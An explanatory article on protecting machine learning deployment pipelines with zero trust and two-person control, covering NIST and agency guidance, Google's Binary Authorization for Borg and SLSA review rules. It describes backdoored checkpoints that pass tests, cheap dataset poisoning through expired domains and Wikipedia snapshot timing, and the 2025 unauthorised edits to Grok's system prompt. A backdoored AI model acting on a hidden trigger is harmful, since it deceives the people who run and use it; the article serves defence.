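# Zero trust and two-person control in machine learning deployment pipelines

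## Deployment pipelines, zero trust and two-person control explained

Zero trust is a way of building computer systems in which no user, machine or program is trusted just because of its place on a network. It came out of corporate and military network security in the 2000s. Two-person control is a much older rule that nobody can carry out a sensitive action alone, and most people know it from films about missile silos. Security agencies now recommend both for machine learning systems, for instance in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with six partner agencies.

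In machine learning, the two ideas apply to the deployment pipeline, the chain of systems that takes data and code through training, evaluation, storage and release to a running model. An artefact is anything the pipeline consumes or produces that can change the model's behaviour, such as datasets, code, configuration files, prompts and model weights. The weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are usually the most valuable artefact because anyone with a copy can run the model without the owner's safeguards. They are also very hard to inspect. Nobody can read a change to a file of several hundred billion numbers and explain its effect, as a programmer can with a change to ten lines of code. Much of the disagreement over how to protect pipelines stems from this difficulty.

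### From raw data to a serving machine

The clearest public accounts of whole pipelines come from projects that release nearly everything they make. Two recent accounts are *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model trained on AMD hardware, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a model that handles text and other media. A company that keeps its weights secret runs broadly the same steps in private.

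A pipeline starts with raw data such as web pages, books, code, images and, for the later stages, example conversations. Crawlers and download scripts fetch the material, engineers filter it, and outside contractors often write or rate the examples. The artefacts at this step are the dataset files, the filtering code and the inventory of where each file came from. More people can affect this step than any other. A stranger who edits a web page before the crawler visits it can put text into the training set without an account on any of the company's systems.

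Next, a researcher submits a training job with training code, a configuration file that sets things like the mixture of data, and a container image, which is the packaged software the job runs inside. A scheduler then assigns the job to machines. From that point the job runs under a service account, an identity that belongs to a program, which can read the data and write the weights. Cluster administrators can usually access whatever the job can.

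Training produces many checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's weights. The Instella-MoE team saved one from every stage of training: pre-training, mid-training, an extension to longer texts, fine-tuning on examples, fine-tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning. Long jobs also save checkpoints at intervals so that they can resume after a crash. A pipeline may therefore hold dozens of sets of weights before release, and the last few are worth almost as much to a thief as the finished model.

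An evaluation program loads a checkpoint, runs it on test questions and records scores. Its service account needs to read the weights, and the engineers who maintain the program can change the questions, the grading code and the results. Somebody who wants a bad model to pass can therefore alter either the model or the test.

Before release, engineers often convert the weights from the format used in training to one that serving software can load. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which describes further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend machines, lists this conversion as a separate stage, alongside two training stages, deployment and benchmark evaluation. The conversion complicates security because it rewrites the file but should preserve the model's behaviour, and a simple comparison of the two files cannot confirm that only the format changed.

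The approved weights then go into a model registry, which stores each version with its provenance, a record of the inputs, process and people that produced it. In the T-Rex pipeline, every stage writes a manifest, a small file that describes the stage, and puts one copy in a central registry and another beside the artefact itself. Anyone who has the weights can therefore trace their lineage even if the central registry is down. However, a person who can overwrite the weights can probably also overwrite the manifest next to them, unless someone has signed it.

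To release a model, an engineer or an automated rule marks one version for production, and a deployment service copies it to the serving machines. There the weights are used alongside other artefacts that can matter a great deal: the system prompt, content filters, sampling settings and the chat template, which is the text wrapper that formats a conversation for the model. In Apertus 1.5, the step-by-step "thinking" mode is a flag in the chat template rather than a separate model, so a one-word change in a text setting turns it on or off. On-call engineers, the deployment service, the serving software and monitoring tools all have some access at this point. On rented machines, the cloud provider's staff may too.

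### Theft and tampering

An attacker can harm a pipeline through theft or tampering. Theft means copying the model's weights. The attacker needs read access to only one copy, and only once, and the owner may not notice because the original is still in place. Nothing the owner does afterwards can undo the theft. Tampering means changing an artefact so that the model behaves differently. It requires write access to almost any part of the pipeline, such as the data, code, configuration, tests or weights. The owner can reverse tampering if they notice it and have kept a good earlier version.

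The steps that matter depend on whether the attacker wants to steal the model or sabotage it. A thief cares about checkpoints, the registry and the serving machines, where the weights are. A saboteur may prefer a dataset or template that nobody guards because it contains nothing to steal. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who takes a harmless model, leaves its weights intact, and uploads it again to a public platform with altered wrapper code and metadata that change its behaviour at run time. The usual integrity checks concentrate on program files and rarely cover templates or configuration, so the altered package can look sound.

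Changed weights are not easy to catch either. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) cites work in which a maliciously trained checkpoint passed standard validation and still responded to inputs its attacker had chosen. Tampering can also lead to theft. *Conjunctive Poisoning* describes a 2022 incident in which a compromised software package connected with PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, let attackers steal login keys from the machines that installed it.

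### Hashes, signatures and attestations

Three basic tools help to detect tampering.

A hash is a short, fixed-length number that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file gives a different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody knows how to make a second file with the same hash. Comparing hashes therefore shows whether two copies are identical, but not who made them.

A digital signature ties a file's hash to a key. The signer uses a private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed that exact file. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating datasets and models, explains that this lets a recipient confirm that nobody altered the artefact in transit.

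An attestation is a signed statement about an artefact or a machine that another system can check. Sentry's attestations list each artefact they cover and its hash. Some hardware can also attest to the software it is running.

None of the three shows that an artefact is sound. A checkpoint trained on a poisoned dataset will still carry a valid signature if the training job was run properly.

### Zero trust

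*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-207, is the standard account of zero trust and describes what the approach was meant to replace. Organisations used to put firewalls around their internal network and give people who had logged in access to a broad collection of resources inside it. This kept many outsiders out, but an attacker who got inside could move from machine to machine with little to stop them, which security people call lateral movement.

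Rose and colleagues compare the old security model to an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and everyone in the terminal is then trusted. They call the area behind the checkpoint the implicit trust zone. The aim of zero trust is to shrink that zone by moving the check as close as possible to the resource being protected. For a model registry, that means checking each request at the registry itself, whatever route it took.

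The idea of zero trust is older than the name. The US Defense Department worked on a scheme it called "black core", and in 2004 the Jericho Forum publicised the case against relying on a single network perimeter. John Kindervag of the research firm Forrester coined the term "zero trust". *Integrating Zero Trust and DevSecOps* (Sanders, Morrow and colleagues, 2021) dates his work to 2009.

NIST's document lays down seven tenets. In plain terms:

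1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource.
2. Systems secure all communication in the same way, whether it comes from inside the organisation's network or outside.
3. Each session needs its own grant of access, with the least privilege that the task requires, and access to one resource does not carry over to another.
4. A dynamic policy governs access. It takes in the requester's identity, the state of the device and sometimes behaviour, time or place.
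5. The organisation monitors the condition of all its devices and trusts none of them inherently.
6. Checks on identity and permission happen before access and continue during the session.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve its policy.

Rose and colleagues call these an ideal, and they accept that a given organisation may not manage all of them in pure form.

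Two components do the work. The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point lets it through or blocks it. The decision point has two parts, a policy engine that makes the choice and a policy administrator that carries it out. Rose and colleagues illustrate the sequence with an employee who wants to reach a personnel database from a company laptop. With a researcher and a checkpoint in a model registry, it goes like this:

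1. The researcher asks for the checkpoint. A small program on the laptop, the agent, catches the request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.
2. The policy engine weighs several kinds of input: the request itself, what it knows about the researcher, the known and observed state of the laptop, the registry's own minimum requirements, and reports of current threats. An unpatched operating system or an odd hour can be enough for a refusal.
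3. If the answer is yes, the policy administrator sets up a channel between the agent and a gateway in front of the registry, for instance by issuing a key for that session. Agent and gateway together form the enforcement point.
4. The encrypted transfer begins. The checkpoint travels over a separate path and never passes through the decision point.
5. The connection closes when the work is done. The policy administrator can also cut it earlier, after a time-out, a failed repeat login or a security alert.

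Programs go through the same procedure as people, which matters in a pipeline because schedulers and jobs make most of the requests. Rose and colleagues described how automated agents should prove their identity as an open issue, and warned that these agents may face a weaker check than a person would, such as a stored key instead of a multi-step login.

US practice is still based on the 2020 design. A NIST guide published in June 2025 describes 19 example systems that follow it, which NIST worked on with 24 collaborators. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) sorts the 152 activities in the Pentagon's zero trust strategy into five phases, so adopting zero trust involves much more than buying a product and switching it on.

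### Two-person control

The official US definition of *two-person control* is stricter than the everyday use of the phrase. NIST's glossary takes its wording from CNSSI 4009, the government's glossary for national security systems. The definition requires continuous surveillance and control of material by at least two authorised people, "each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task, and each familiar with the security requirements.

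Two-person control requires each person to be able to tell a correct procedure from an incorrect one, so having two people in the room is not enough.

Two-person integrity is a related system of storage and handling that prevents anyone from accessing certain cryptographic keys alone by requiring at least two authorised people to be present. As with two-person control, each person must be able to detect incorrect procedures. Strict government usage reserves "two-person control" for the secure-communications material of nuclear command and control, but most writers outside government use it for all such rules.

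The glossary lists a computer security version, NIST's *dual authorization*, which requires the presence and actions of two authorised people and keeps the detection condition. NIST's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, is looser. It treats dual authorization as another name for two-person control, but its explanation requires only the approval of two authorised individuals. An organisation could meet that requirement with a second person who clicks "approve" on something they do not understand. Software can withhold access until the second approval arrives, but it cannot ensure that the second person understands what they are approving.

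Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, a history written at Sandia National Laboratories, traces the two-person rule to the protection of money at least a century before the Cold War, where people commonly place its origin. In 1855 a British railway company carried gold from London towards Paris in safes with two different locks, and kept the keys apart so that nobody could open a safe on the train. Thieves stole the gold after one insider supplied a wax impression of the first key and the gang's leader copied the second, which was in an unlocked cupboard. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association recommended, mostly because of legal liability, that companies open and close their vaults in the presence of two persons. By 1914 a safe deposit company could tell a court that its boxes opened only with two keys, one held by the customer and the other by the company.

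The nuclear version of two-person control appears in the record in 1962, when President Kennedy issued a memorandum on locks for the American weapons in NATO's hands. Its attachment listed the dangers the locks should guard against, beginning with "an individual psychotic". Some of these locks used split knowledge, with one man setting half of the code and a second man setting the other half. The US Air Force later marked out "no-lone zones" around its weapons, where nobody may be alone. Each person working there must have passed a reliability programme, know the task, have completed safety training, be designated for the job and be able to detect an incorrect or unlawful act quickly. Pedersen points out that the last requirement was missing from a Navy-sponsored report of 1979, which called only for two-person access.

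Cryptographers found a way to enforce mathematically that nobody can act alone. In 1979 Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret number into *n* shares so that any *k* of them recover it, while *k* − 1 reveal nothing. The method picks a random polynomial of degree *k* − 1 whose value at zero is the secret, and gives each holder a different point on the curve. With *k* = 2 the curve is a straight line. Two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point reveals nothing because a line can be drawn from it to any possible value at zero. The arithmetic uses a finite set of numbers, which makes the secrecy exact. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, uses this method to protect a recovery key for the internet's address system, and at least five holders must combine their shares to rebuild the key. Secret sharing guarantees how many people must take part, but not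 that any of them would notice an improper request.

Two-person control offers little protection when both people are under the same pressure. In 2004 robbers in Northern Ireland took relatives of two Northern Bank officials hostage. Both officials held keys to the vault, and they let the gang take £26.5 million. Two-person control also fails when the two people collude, so NIST advises organisations in its control catalogue to consider rotating approvers.

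Separation of duties and multifactor login both resemble two-person control. Separation of duties divides a process into steps and gives the steps to different people, so that the engineer who trains a model cannot also release it. Each person still acts alone within their own step, so the one who handles releases could push out a tampered model unaided. Two-person control requires two people for the release itself. Pedersen notes that banks and IT departments often call this "separation of duties" as well. Multifactor login requires one person to give two or more proofs of identity, such as a password and a hardware key. This makes an account harder to steal but does not limit what its rightful owner does with it.

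### Why the two go together

Rose and colleagues acknowledge that zero trust does not stop every attack. An attacker with a personnel officer's credentials and company laptop may still get into the employee database, because the officer's account is authorized to use it. The same limit applies to an insider at a machine learning company, meaning someone who misuses legitimate access, and to an outsider using that person's account. Zero trust can keep a researcher's account out of systems the researcher doesn't need, and it may refuse access when behaviour is unusual. But a researcher whose job is to copy checkpoints can still pass every check while copying one for a foreign government. Two-person control addresses this gap by limiting what a correctly identified person can do alone.

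Two-person control depends in turn on zero trust. A rule that two people must approve a release gives little protection if one attacker can sign in as both of them or reach the weights by a route that bypasses approval. Checks on identity and device make the two approvals harder to fake, and a gateway in front of each resource blocks those routes. A pipeline's policy engine plainly needs both zero trust and two-person control. Rose and colleagues warn that an administrator who can edit the engine's rules may be able to make unapproved changes, and they propose logging and auditing those changes. An audit may find the altered rule only after someone has stolen the weights, whereas a second administrator who understands the rules could stop the edit before it takes effect.

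## The view that existing security controls suffice once data and weights are covered

One view is that a deployment pipeline needs little beyond hashes, signatures, access policies and two-person rules, all of which are older than language models. On this view, an organisation should protect datasets, model weights and other artefacts that can change a model's behaviour with the controls it already applies to source code and production servers. The clearest official statement of this view is *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the NSA's AI Security Center published in April 2024 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies write that models are software and, like other software, may have vulnerabilities or contain malicious code.

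The agencies say that an organisation can "significantly reduce the risks involved" by following their advice, but they do not call these controls sufficient, and they expect the advice to change as the field does. Even so, nearly all of the advice uses familiar controls, for good reasons.

### The case for ordinary controls

Encryption and hashing work regardless of what a file contains. Encryption protects a checkpoint as well as it protects a payroll database, and a hash reveals one altered number among several hundred billion as reliably as one altered character in a program. The difficulty of reading weights therefore matters much less for theft than for tampering. A colleague deciding whether an engineer should get a copy of a checkpoint has to know who is asking, from which machine and for what job, but does not have to understand the weights.

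Many of the security problems around a model are also ordinary ones. Agencies from eight countries, including the NSA, write in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* that most risks to machine learning infrastructure and hardware mirror the risks to conventional systems. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) published this supply chain guidance and dates it to 6 March 2026. The agencies cite an AI library that attackers compromised in 2024, so that people who installed it also installed cryptocurrency-mining malware. Fixing packages at known versions and restricting what they can reach would limit that attack in any software, with or without a model. The agencies give cases but no counts, so the guidance doesn't show what share of attacks on pipelines is of this kind.

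Another argument for this view is organisational. Organisations typically run AI systems inside their existing IT environments, and a separate security regime for AI would divide responsibility between two teams, each of which might assume the other was covering the boundary between them. NSA and its partners advise making one person accountable for the security of both the AI system and the organisation as a whole. Familiar controls also come with trained staff, auditors and working tools, which a new control designed for model weights would initially lack.

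A company's existing controls may not include two-person control, however. The agencies tie much of their advice to the Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a minimum set of practices that CISA and NIST recommend to every organisation. Beside the advice on two-person control, they cite goal 2.E, which concerns keeping administrator accounts separate from ordinary user accounts. A company could meet that goal with every administrator working alone. A company that has only reached the baseline would therefore have to add two-person control over weights, at extra cost.

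### What the agencies ask for

The advice on weights is the most demanding part of the document. An organisation should put them behind an access control system, limit access to privileged users, and apply both two-person control and two-person integrity. Under the official definitions, the second person must also know enough to notice an incorrect procedure.

The agencies cover all this in one sentence, as an example of how to close a blind spot. They do not say how to enforce the two-person requirement. Software could withhold the file until a colleague approves, two people could each hold part of a key, or a written procedure could tell staff to work in pairs. Any of these would fit the text, but the choice matters because a lone insider can ignore a written procedure.

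For storage, the agencies advise organisations to encrypt weights on disk and keep the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds and uses keys without releasing them. They also advise keeping the weights in an isolated place, such as a protected vault or a separate, highly restricted part of the network. Organisations should archive a hash and an encrypted copy of each release somewhere tamper-proof and store the keys elsewhere, so that someone who stole the archived copy could not decrypt it.

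Version control is the document's clearest example of applying a software practice to machine learning. Programmers have long used it to record who changed which line and to restore earlier versions. The agencies ask for the same treatment of models, parameters, configurations, data and tests. Covering tests closes a gap, because someone who edited the evaluation questions to get a bad model through would leave a record. If a release is compromised, the organisation can return to the last good version, and the agencies recommend preparing automated rollbacks for this.

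For training data, they recommend a catalogue of trusted and valid sources to protect against poisoning and backdoors. They also prefer attribute-based access rules to role-based ones. A role-based rule might let any machine learning engineer read the registry, while an attribute-based rule can require that the engineer belongs to a particular project and is using a managed laptop. This is much closer to what zero trust calls for.

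The document gives only limited support to the view that existing controls suffice, because the agencies wrote it for organisations that run models built by somebody else. NSA said it was intended for owners of national security systems and defence companies, and the agencies refer readers to separate 2023 guidelines for design and development. The recommendation of two-person control therefore fits an aircraft manufacturer that hosts a bought-in model better than the company that trained it. The developer has much more to guard, including dozens of checkpoints, and its researchers need the weights for their daily work. An organisation running an unmodified model that anyone can download, by contrast, has no secret to protect and needs the controls only against tampering. Applying the advice to developers may well be sensible, but the agencies have not argued that it would be enough for them.

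### Two access requests under zero trust

The agencies tell organisations to apply zero trust to an AI system's architecture and leave the details to general guidance. NIST's draft outline of security controls for predictive AI (2026) is more specific. It suggests giving training pipelines and inference services (the programs that run a finished model) unique identities, and restricting each service account to particular datasets, model artefacts and computing resources. NIST doesn't prescribe credential lifetimes or log fields, so the values in this example are only plausible choices.

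| | A training job reads a dataset | A serving job loads weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A service identity that the scheduler creates for this one job, linked to the researcher who submitted it | An identity for the serving program on one particular machine |
| Attributes checked | The container image matches an approved hash; the job is on the training cluster; the approved configuration lists this dataset; the dataset's signature is valid | The machine belongs to the production group; its attestation shows approved software; the requested hash is the one marked for production in the registry |
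| Policy | Read version 12 of this dataset; no writing, no other datasets, no connection to the internet | Read this release only; decrypt it in memory; no writing to the registry or to other storage |
| Credential lifetime | One hour, renewable until the job ends | Ten minutes, for a single load |
| Log entry | Time, job, researcher, image hash, dataset version, policy version, decision, amount read | Time, machine, attestation result, weights hash, release approval, key used, decision, amount sent |

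A large training run can last for weeks, so the job has to renew its one-hour credential hundreds of times, and each renewal checks its access again. If the company suspends the researcher's account, the job loses access to the data within the hour. Somebody who steals the credential has at most an hour to use it, and only from a machine that passes the other checks. Under the older practice of storing a permanent key in a configuration file, a thief could still use the key months later.

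NSA's *AI Data Security* (May 2025), released jointly with CISA, the FBI and partners from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that a training run verify a database's certificate before reading it. If the check fails, the organisation should abort the run and audit the whole database for changes.

The serving job needs its file only once, so its credential can expire much sooner. If the weights take up 800 gigabytes and the log records 1,600 gigabytes sent to one machine, somebody should find out why. But once the machine has loaded the weights, the decision point has little control over what an administrator of that machine does with the copy in memory.

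The agencies' advice on two-person control does not discuss the difference between a person requesting the weights and a program loading them. Serving machines restart at all hours, and a replacement may load the weights with nobody present. If the rule applied to every load, two people would have to be on call for each restart. It would be more practical for two people to approve the registry entry that marks a hash for production, and for the policy engine to then compare each load with that entry. A researcher who wants to copy the weights by hand would still need a second person at the time of the request.

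Both requests could also pass every check and still do harm, because none of these checks would detect a dataset that an attacker had poisoned before anyone signed it.

### CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model

Few organisations could move to zero trust access all at once. CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* describes the stages of the transition. It divides an organisation's systems into five pillars: identity, devices, networks, applications and workloads, and data. Three capabilities apply to all five: visibility and analytics, automation and orchestration, and governance.

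In a machine learning pipeline, the identity pillar covers researchers and service accounts. Devices include laptops and training machines, and workloads include training jobs and serving programs. Datasets belong under data. Weights presumably do too, but the zero trust model has no separate entry for them, so an organisation has to decide to treat them that way.

The draft of 2021 had three stages, as GovWin's *CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model Seeks to Optimize Federal Cybersecurity* describes. Version 2, from April 2023, has four, because CISA added one called Initial for organisations just setting out. Applied to a model registry, they look roughly like this:

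- Traditional: an administrator grants access by hand when a researcher joins, and the permission stays until someone remembers to remove it. Each system keeps its own logs.
- Initial: the organisation begins to automate these grants and adjusts some permissions afterwards. It starts to bring its logs together.
- Advanced: one central system controls identity, and the pillars inform each other. A laptop that misses a security update can lose access to the registry, for example.
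- Optimal: the system grants just enough access at the moment of need and withdraws it automatically. Policy responds to what monitoring picks up.

The two worked requests are close to the Optimal stage. A company whose training jobs all share one permanent key is at the Traditional stage, even if its cluster is modern. CISA, quoted in SecurityWeek, explains that each pillar can advance at its own pace until further progress requires coordination between them. Industrial Cyber's *CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model version 2.0 offers continued modernization efforts* adds that every stage requires more protection, detail and complexity than the one before.

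Version 2 also added functions that suit a machine learning pipeline well, though CISA did not write them for one. In its response to public comments, CISA (2023) lists a new function for deployment workflows, which formalises how code reaches production, restricts access to production systems and encourages immutable workloads. Engineers replace these programs with new versions and never edit them while they run. CISA also expanded the functions for data encryption and key management, and added one for categorising data. An organisation that applied these to weights would have to list every checkpoint it holds.

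RAND uses the same stages in its recommendations for protecting weights. However, the stages measure automation and coordination, so they are of little help in assessing two-person control. An organisation could reach Optimal in every pillar while one administrator could still release a model alone.

### Official guidance in late 2026

Since April 2024 the agencies have extended their advice most on data. *AI Data Security* asks organisations to sign original datasets, and whoever revises one to sign the revision. It says a provenance database should record all changes in an append-only ledger, so that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". This partly resembles two-person control, but one person can still change the data alone, and the ledger only makes it likely that somebody finds out. The guidance contains no two-person rule for datasets, although it tells organisations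 to secure data against insiders from the moment they acquire it.

The same guidance shows where ordinary controls protect data well and where they are insufficient. Some public image datasets are lists of web links. When a linked domain expires, an attacker can buy it and change the content behind the link. The agencies estimate that buying about $1,000 worth of domains is often enough to poison a dataset effectively, and that $60 was enough for COYO-700M. Hashes solve this problem almost completely. The curator records a hash for each item, and the person downloading the dataset discards any item that no longer matches.

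Wikipedia is harder to protect because it publishes snapshots of its text twice a month at known times. An attacker can edit pages just before a snapshot so that it captures the changes before volunteers undo them. The guidance cites an analysis in which attackers could have poisoned as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Hashing the snapshot would not help, because the text would already be poisoned when the hash was computed. Curators can vary the order in which pages are captured or freeze edits long enough for review, but the agencies admit that both remedies rely on a curator who can recognise a malicious edit.

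Pages that a crawler gathers from the open web have no curator. An integrity check compares an artefact with a version known to be good, and no such version exists for these pages. The agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different sites, and they advise organisations not to use crawled data for now if they cannot check it properly. They describe filtering at this scale as "a best-effort endeavor". This admission seriously weakens the view that existing controls suffice, because developers of large language models depend heavily on crawled text.

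Newly trained weights have a similar problem because each training run produces a new file, with no earlier good copy to compare it with. In 2024, the agencies recommended testing a model thoroughly after any modification and running a full evaluation before redeploying it. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend a registry of model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved. But a model with a backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, may still pass those tests. It would then enter the registry as an approved version, and everybody would run it.

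This supply chain guidance says, almost as plainly as the 2024 document did, that security considerations for any new software, system or dataset still apply to machine learning components. It covers data and models in some detail, recommending that organisations quarantine outside data on isolated systems until they have tested it and keep an inventory of a model's components. It also recommends least privilege for software, but does not name zero trust or two-person control.

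NIST's work is the most literal attempt to extend existing controls. Its catalogue, SP 800-53, lists hundreds of controls, and an overlay adapts a selection of them to a particular kind of system. The January 2026 outline of an overlay for predictive AI assumes that an organisation has NIST's moderate set of controls in place and adds what predictive AI requires. For example, it adds data pipelines and model configuration to the baseline that an organisation must track, and warns that a minor configuration change can significantly alter a model's behaviour. NIST has not so far proposed dual authorization, the catalogue's version of two-person control, for the overlay, though it says its list of proposed controls is incomplete.

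The overlays are also late. NIST planned to publish the first drafts for comment by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027, but the project's page lists no draft newer than the January outline. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* after an executive order required agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The page lists training data and model weights among the components that the overlays will cover. One planned volume is for AI developers, whom the 2024 guidance left out, and NIST (2025) has proposed mapping its catalogue to its existing advice on secure model development.

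Other documents from 2026 have less to do with data and weights. In June, CISA published a guide to help federal agencies move their network access towards zero trust (Mascellino, 2026, *New CISA Guide Helps Agencies Adopt SASE For Zero Trust*). In September, it published guidance on planting decoys for intruders (Arghire, 2026, *CISA Releases Cyber Decoy Guidance to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Defenses*). In May, CISA, the NSA and partner agencies issued a guide to adopting AI agents, according to Mondaq.

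Almost none of this is binding. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced the data guidance and "encouraged" federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. CISA calls its maturity model one of many roadmaps. Under NIST's overlays, each organisation will tailor and apply the controls as needed. A private company that trains a large model can ignore all of these documents without breaking any rule they create.

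Firmer obligations apply inside the US government, but they concern zero trust in general. ExecutiveGov reports that the Defense Department has set itself a deadline of 2027. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Discovery Phase* (2026) places 91 of the 152 activities in the department's strategy at the level the department calls Target. But the NSA describes its phases as "not doctrinal", so a military organisation can arrange the work to suit itself. Congress may yet set stricter rules on AI. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 gave the Pentagon separate instructions on AI, according to Mondaq. Any requirement written into defence contracts would bind the companies that sign them.

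Civilian agencies have a general legal duty to protect their information and systems, and they are already adopting zero trust, though often from incomplete plans. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 22 of them in *Cybersecurity* (2026), published on 18 November. Almost all had a zero trust plan, but by August only five had fully addressed the selected White House and NIST guidance in their planning. Officials cited limited staff and money, among other reasons. GAO made 40 recommendations, several of them about documenting the maturity of the most valuable systems on CISA's scale. The Department of Energy's plan did not yet fully cover identifying the actors in its IT environment, which an agency must do before it can fill in even the first row of the two access requests.

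## The view that nobody should be able to act on production alone

In their 2024 guidance, the agencies ask for two-person control over weights but don't specify how an organisation should enforce it. Google and Anthropic have published much more detailed answers, as has the group behind SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open specification for protecting the process that turns source code into running software. All three want software to block sensitive actions on production systems, which serve real users, until a second authorised person approves.

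Google calls access unilateral if someone can get it without another authorised person's approval. Preventing malice is only one of its reasons for removing such access. A rule against acting alone applies equally to a dishonest employee, an outsider with a stolen account and an honest engineer who has permissions by mistake, so the company doesn't need to work out which of them it is facing.

### Two ways into production

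In an account of its production controls last updated in June 2024, Google names two main ways to reach a running service. One is administrative access, where a person signs in and acts on the service directly. The other is the software supply chain, where a person changes code or configuration that the service will later use.

A two-person rule on only one of these paths is easy to avoid. Suppose a company requires a second approver for every login to its serving machines but lets engineers release code alone. An engineer can steal the weights without logging in by adding a few lines to the serving program that send them to an outside address, then waiting for the next release. If the company instead reviews every line of code but lets administrators log in alone, an administrator can copy or replace the weights by hand.

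In 2025, xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, had two incidents involving changes of this kind to a system prompt. In February, an employee added an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to a cofounder quoted by Fortune (2025), the employee thought the change would help and didn't ask anyone to confirm it. Users noticed the instruction because xAI makes the prompt public.

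In May, Grok began bringing up theories of "white genocide" in South Africa after what xAI called an unauthorized modification to its prompt. This time xAI had a review process, but it admitted in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that someone had circumvented it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI promised further checks on employees' changes to the prompt. Both incidents are easy cases for a second reviewer, because a colleague could have read either change in under a minute and would probably have objected. The circumvention in May also suggests why Google wants a machine to enforce the review.

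### The supply chain path

Google runs most of its services on Borg, a system that assigns programs to machines and launches more than four billion containers a week, according to Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*. Binary Authorization for Borg, or BAB, is the check that a program must pass before Borg will run it. Google describes four steps that lead up to the check:

1. **Code review.** Most of Google's code is in one repository, and at least one engineer other than the author must approve each change. The owners of a system must approve changes to it.
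2. **Verifiable build.** An isolated build system, which the engineers requesting the build cannot reach into, turns the code into a program. It also produces signed provenance that lists the source, the dependencies, the build settings and the hash of the result.
3. **Container.** The build system's output goes into a container image. A configuration file tells Borg which image to run and with what settings.
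4. **Service identity.** The program runs under an identity that belongs to the service. It uses cryptographic credentials to prove that identity whenever it asks another service for data.

Each service has its own BAB policy, and changing the policy is a code change that needs review. The default policy has three requirements. Google must be able to trace the image to human-readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months. The build must start from a specified place in the repository, which generally means that somebody reviewed the code. The configuration must go through review, so an engineer cannot change a command-line setting without someone else's review.

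Borg enforces the service's policy at the fourth step. Its central controller, Borg Prime, also issues the certificates that programs use to identify themselves. When someone submits a job, Borg Prime checks with BAB whether the job meets the policy. If it doesn't, Borg Prime withholds the certificate and the job does not start, even if the person submitting it has permission to deploy that service.

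Withholding the certificate helps protect the weights even if an engineer gets an unreviewed program running on another machine. Without the certificate, the program cannot prove to the storage service that it is the model server, so the service should not release the weights. This applies zero trust to software, because access depends on the identity of a reviewed program rather than on the network or the person who launched the program.

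BAB also rechecks running jobs at least once a day, because a job may have started under an older policy or through an emergency procedure. When BAB finds a job that breaks the current policy, it notifies the service's owners and leaves the fix to them. A daily check is probably fast enough to deal with a neglected service but far too slow to stop a theft, since 800 gigabytes of weights take about eleven minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection.

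At Google, services without sensitive data may have a looser BAB policy or none, and development jobs can run with fewer controls. Because some programs will always run without BAB, Google keeps them on separate machines, so that an attacker who takes over one of them cannot move on to a production service on the same hardware. An AI developer copying this arrangement would have to be careful about treating a training cluster as a development system, because the cluster holds the model weights as well as experiments and half-finished code. Google's rule requires BAB for identities with access to sensitive information, and weights should surely count.

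### SLSA's two-party review

Google put the main ideas of BAB into SLSA, which other organisations can adopt without using Borg. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced that November, added a four-level Source Track covering how people write, review and manage code. Level 1 requires a version control system, and Level 2 requires a reliable history with a signed record of how each revision came about. Level 3 requires the system to enforce the organisation's own technical rules continuously, and Level 4 adds two-party review.

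SLSA's *Source* requires at Level 4 that two or more trusted persons agree to every change to a protected branch before it is merged. A protected branch is a line of development covered by these rules, usually the one that releases come from. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. A trusted author counts as one of the two, so most changes need one reviewer, but a change from an untrusted author needs two.

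Several further conditions close off ways to cheat. In its analysis of threats, SLSA gives an attack for most of them:

- Approval applies to the final revision only. Otherwise an attacker could get a harmless version approved and then edit it.
- Approval applies to one repository and branch. An attacker could otherwise have a friend approve the change in a separate copy of the project and carry the approval over.
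- Every intermediate version needs the same process. An attacker can submit one commit that adds malicious code and another that removes it, so that the reviewer sees no net change. The malicious version would still be in the project's history, where somebody could run it.
- Reviewers must get a clear view of what the change does. For an image file, the system should show the picture and not a list of altered bytes.

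Automated accounts can weaken two-person control because an engineer who controls a bot can propose a change as the bot and approve it as themselves. SLSA's usual remedy is to bar bots from contributing and reviewing, or to require more human reviews where a bot is involved. But Level 4 also lets an organisation give a "trusted robot" a permanent exception if no single person can influence its identity or code. The exception is therefore safe only if the bot's own code goes through two-party review or something equivalent.

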